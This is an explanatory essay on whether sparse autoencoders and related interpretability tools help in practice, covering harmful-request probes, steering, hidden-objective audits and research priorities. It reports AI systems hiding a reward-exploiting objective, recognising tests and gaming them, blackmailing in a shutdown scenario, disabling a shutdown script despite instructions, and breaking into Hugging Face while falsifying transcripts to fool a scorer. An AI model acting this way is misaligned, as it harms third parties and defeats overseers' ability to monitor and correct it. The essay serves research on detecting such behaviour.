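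Two decompositions can use different units and still show similar steps. Lindsey and colleagues used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues studied the same task using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. The two accounts are much the same, but Arora and colleagues knew which steps to look for. It would be more convincing if two teams traced the same prompt in the same model, one with neurons and one with features, and wrote down the steps before seeing each other's graphs.

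## What has following features made possible in practice?

If an SAE has found the concepts that a model uses, its features should help people do something useful, such as detect a harmful request or change the model's behaviour. Tasks like these test understanding without relying on anyone's judgement of whether a feature looks interpretable, as long as researchers also try simpler methods on the same tasks. For example, ablating the graffiti feature improved an image classifier, but SpuFix improved it slightly more without an SAE. Most other such comparisons use language models.

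### Detecting harmful requests

The simplest rival to an SAE is a linear probe. It computes a single score, $w \cdot x + b$, from a model's activation vector $x$, and researchers train the weights $w$ on labelled examples. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of only $k$ features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i\in S} v_i f_i + b, \qquad |S| = k.$$

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used linear probes and SAE probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less likely than a linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts.

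The training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording designed to make a model comply with a harmful request). The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training set. It also included requests that only look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text in capital letters.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

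The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On familiar prompts it scored 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations, and on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. An SAE can do this even when its reconstruction is good. Suppose the activation vectors have a length of 10, and harmful requests differ from harmless ones by one unit along a single direction. Leaving out this direction adds only about 1% of the squared length to the SAE's error, but no probe can recover the difference from the SAE's output.

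Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model has no simple concept of harmful intent or has one that the SAE failed to learn. The distinction makes little difference to someone who wants to detect harmful requests.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on 113 datasets under four kinds of difficulty: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. On average, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, in all four. The researchers then ran an easier test, in which SAE probes could raise the average by doing better on only some datasets. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Adding SAE probes brought no consistent gain.

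One exception is a study by Bricken and colleagues, described by Smith and colleagues, in which SAE probes had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology. Those probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes with a learned attention step could do about as well without an SAE.

### Steering with features

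Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it does. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of getting two Gemma 2 models to work a given concept into their answers. They took the concepts from written descriptions of SAE features, so each concept had a matching feature. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gave an overall score of zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with SAE features scored less than 0.2.

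The written descriptions of features may be part of the problem. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. The features had similar top examples, and both directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

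The features differed in what they connected to. The one with no effect fed into features for writing colours as numeric codes. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green instead, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Both features were about green, but the usual descriptions left out what the model used each one for.

To test whether connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored the rank of the feature that changed the answer from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random ranking would average 0.5.

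| Evidence about each feature | Average score of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Top examples and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using the top examples, which is how researchers most often name a feature, was barely better than guessing. Knowing the later features helped more, but with only ten groups, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anyone who steers with a feature chosen by its label may therefore have picked the wrong one, even if the SAE contains the right one.

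### Finding what nobody was looking for

Peng and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile these failures with the successes in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Researchers who know which concept they are looking for can collect examples of it and train a probe or a steering direction. An SAE has to cover everything with one dictionary, so it will often be less precise about any one concept. But it can help researchers find concepts they haven't thought of and so couldn't collect examples of. Nanda, Engels and colleagues came to much the same view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), after their own work on SAEs at Google DeepMind.

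Smith and colleagues made such a discovery during their probing experiment. They compared each feature's average strength on the harmful and harmless training prompts,

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid \text{harmless}],$$

and looked at the features with the largest differences. One of the best at separating the two sets responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, because the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The researchers corrected this and other differences in formatting before the final comparison. The SAE had therefore helped the linear probe that went on to beat it.

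It was a real discovery, but it did not require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a harder search. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. Three of them found the hidden objective, using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth failed, but it had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so its failure doesn't establish how much the features contributed. Measuring that would require comparing teams that had the SAE but no training data with teams that had the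 data but no SAE.

Researchers have also found features in scientific models. In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons. These matches are more a check on the SAE than a discovery about proteins. More usefully, some features were active on proteins whose database entries lacked the corresponding annotation, which gives biologists hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

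These cases fit the distinction between unknown and known concepts, but Peng and colleagues drew it after most of the results were available. It also does not imply that SAEs are good at discovery in absolute terms. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that three of four current SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the known concepts in artificial data, although the SAEs explained around 71% of the variance.

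### Audits before release

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, its rate of misaligned behaviour on the existing tests had dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly suppressed this awareness, so the rate without it may be higher than 8%.

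This is one of the clearest practical successes for looking inside a model. Telling the model in a prompt that it wasn't being tested would hardly have worked, because a test could include the same assurance. But Nanda and colleagues report that SAE features did no better than ordinary steering, which doesn't require an SAE. This is to be expected, since the auditors already knew which concept they wanted to suppress.

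Features have been more useful to auditors when there were several possible causes to choose between. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, playing an AI assistant that faces shutdown, could blackmail the person responsible. It normally recognises the test and refuses. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one was connected to features for acting on it. The others were connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening the feature connected to action made the model blackmail the person, while strengthening the others had no effect. The experiment identifies a feature worth monitoring, but it doesn't establish that the same feature would be the cause if a model resorted to blackmail without anyone altering its features.

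A newer tool replaces the dictionary with written descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation $h$ into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Reinforcement learning trains both to keep $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$ small. An SAE has the same objective but uses a short list of active features instead of a paragraph of text.

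In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these cases with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines. Some succeeded without the misaligned model's training data.

The descriptions are easier to read than features but harder to check. Training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the activation, not directly for being true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can hallucinate the thoughts an auditor is looking for, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text. An SAE feature, by contrast, has a definite direction that researchers can ablate.

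### Neurons as a free alternative

Using a model's own neurons requires neither a dictionary nor labels. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice as well as interpretable. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them, automated descriptions of those passages, and the concepts each neuron adds to the residual stream.

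The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This agrees with the SAE results, where methods that used labels also did better when labels were available. For steering, the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream worked about as well as trained methods.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for behaviour they had not specified. They compared each neuron in a further-trained model with its counterpart in the original, which is possible because the two models share the same neurons. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which make a model act differently when a particular trigger appears. Neurons can therefore be used to find unknown behaviours, as SAEs can. If neurons turn out to be about as good at this, it will matter that they need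 less compute.

They also studied "unlearning", which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it, and they used the neurons to help show how. A model could score low on a test of that knowledge in either case. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to release the weights, because users might be able to bring hidden knowledge back.

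### When reading the model's words is enough

Nanda and colleagues give an example in which nobody needed to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems one at a time and learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of self-preservation, so the researchers read its written reasoning. The reasoning was confused, because the model could not both finish the problems and comply with the request. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This change tested the explanation with far less work than tracing features through a model of that size would have taken.

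Written reasoning is a less reliable guide when a model has a motive to alter it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to falsify these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better ones.

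Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one, and METR could not query the main model afterwards. The incident is therefore no evidence about whether features would have helped. It also does not show that monitoring from outside fails, because OpenAI's usual monitor of written reasoning was not running. OpenAI concluded that this monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

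Outside monitoring may be getting harder, though. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Transcripts reveal less when a model does more of its reasoning silently, so internal methods could add more.

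### Why two leading teams changed course

Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic SAE research in March 2025. Smith and colleagues explain that the probing result alone would not have led to this decision, but other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, steering and unlearning. Most of the successes Smith and colleagues knew of involved narrow or contrived tasks. They argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods.

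In December 2025 the team announced a broader turn to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now starts from a safety problem and a measurable proxy task, and no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering. Researchers try prompting, steering and probes before more complex methods. Nanda and colleagues regret spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, because they never knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to become useful.

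Features still have a limited role in this programme, mainly for exploring a model when nobody knows what is causing its behaviour. The team is still interested in using sparse autoencoders to find evidence that a model is scheming. It also recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders.

Anthropic's team had pursued full decomposition for longer. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This was due more to new demands on the team than to the failures of SAEs. Lindsey cites the decline of written reasoning as a source of evidence, as well as unwanted behaviour by Claude and other systems, including cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know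 what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thoughts that a model does not express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

At Anthropic, features have become one tool among several. Anthropic reported that participants in its fellows programme were still developing a new variant, turn-averaged SAEs, in June 2026. Other recent tools do not use a dictionary of features. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts present at a middle layer using the average rate at which later activations change with earlier ones, taken over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate average to each group and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The resulting lens, still one linear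 map per layer, revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

### The case for the ambitious project

A method can pass a practical test without providing much understanding. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every model that deceives more carefully. They recommend checking regularly whether a task still represents the real goal. But someone who does not know how the model produces a lie may not notice when the task stops representing that goal, which is a reason to keep studying the mechanism.

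*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related argument about incentives. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and if researchers judge this work only against less demanding methods that work from outside the model, the projects that survive will be those that improve a metric, whether or not they explain anything. One commenter on the December 2025 announcement also doubted that anyone can plan scientific breakthroughs around their expected uses, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to justify their work that way in advance.

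Nanda and colleagues accept part of this. Their team disagrees about how much undirected research to do, and they think some researchers should pursue it. But they claim that too many already prefer it, and that a project should usually yield a testable result within weeks. That standard seems reasonable for choosing among small projects, but it is harsher for full decomposition, where a half-finished account may not beat a linear probe on any task.

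The flaws of today's SAEs may also be fixable. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that some future form of SAE might be useful for understanding and controlling networks, even though current ones did not pass their tests. Smith and colleagues mention Matryoshka SAEs, whose fairly small change to the training objective seems to have substantially reduced feature absorption.

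Cammarata is more optimistic because he thinks the field has been studying the wrong object. If neurons are already interpretable, poor results from SAEs are evidence only against using SAEs to understand the network, not against understanding it at all. He proposes studying neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments at a scale people could not manage. Tigges and colleagues have tried a small version of this. Using an agent's description of a neuron, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. This is a demanding test of the description because the text has to be new, but it only tests what activates a neuron, not what the network as a whole will do.
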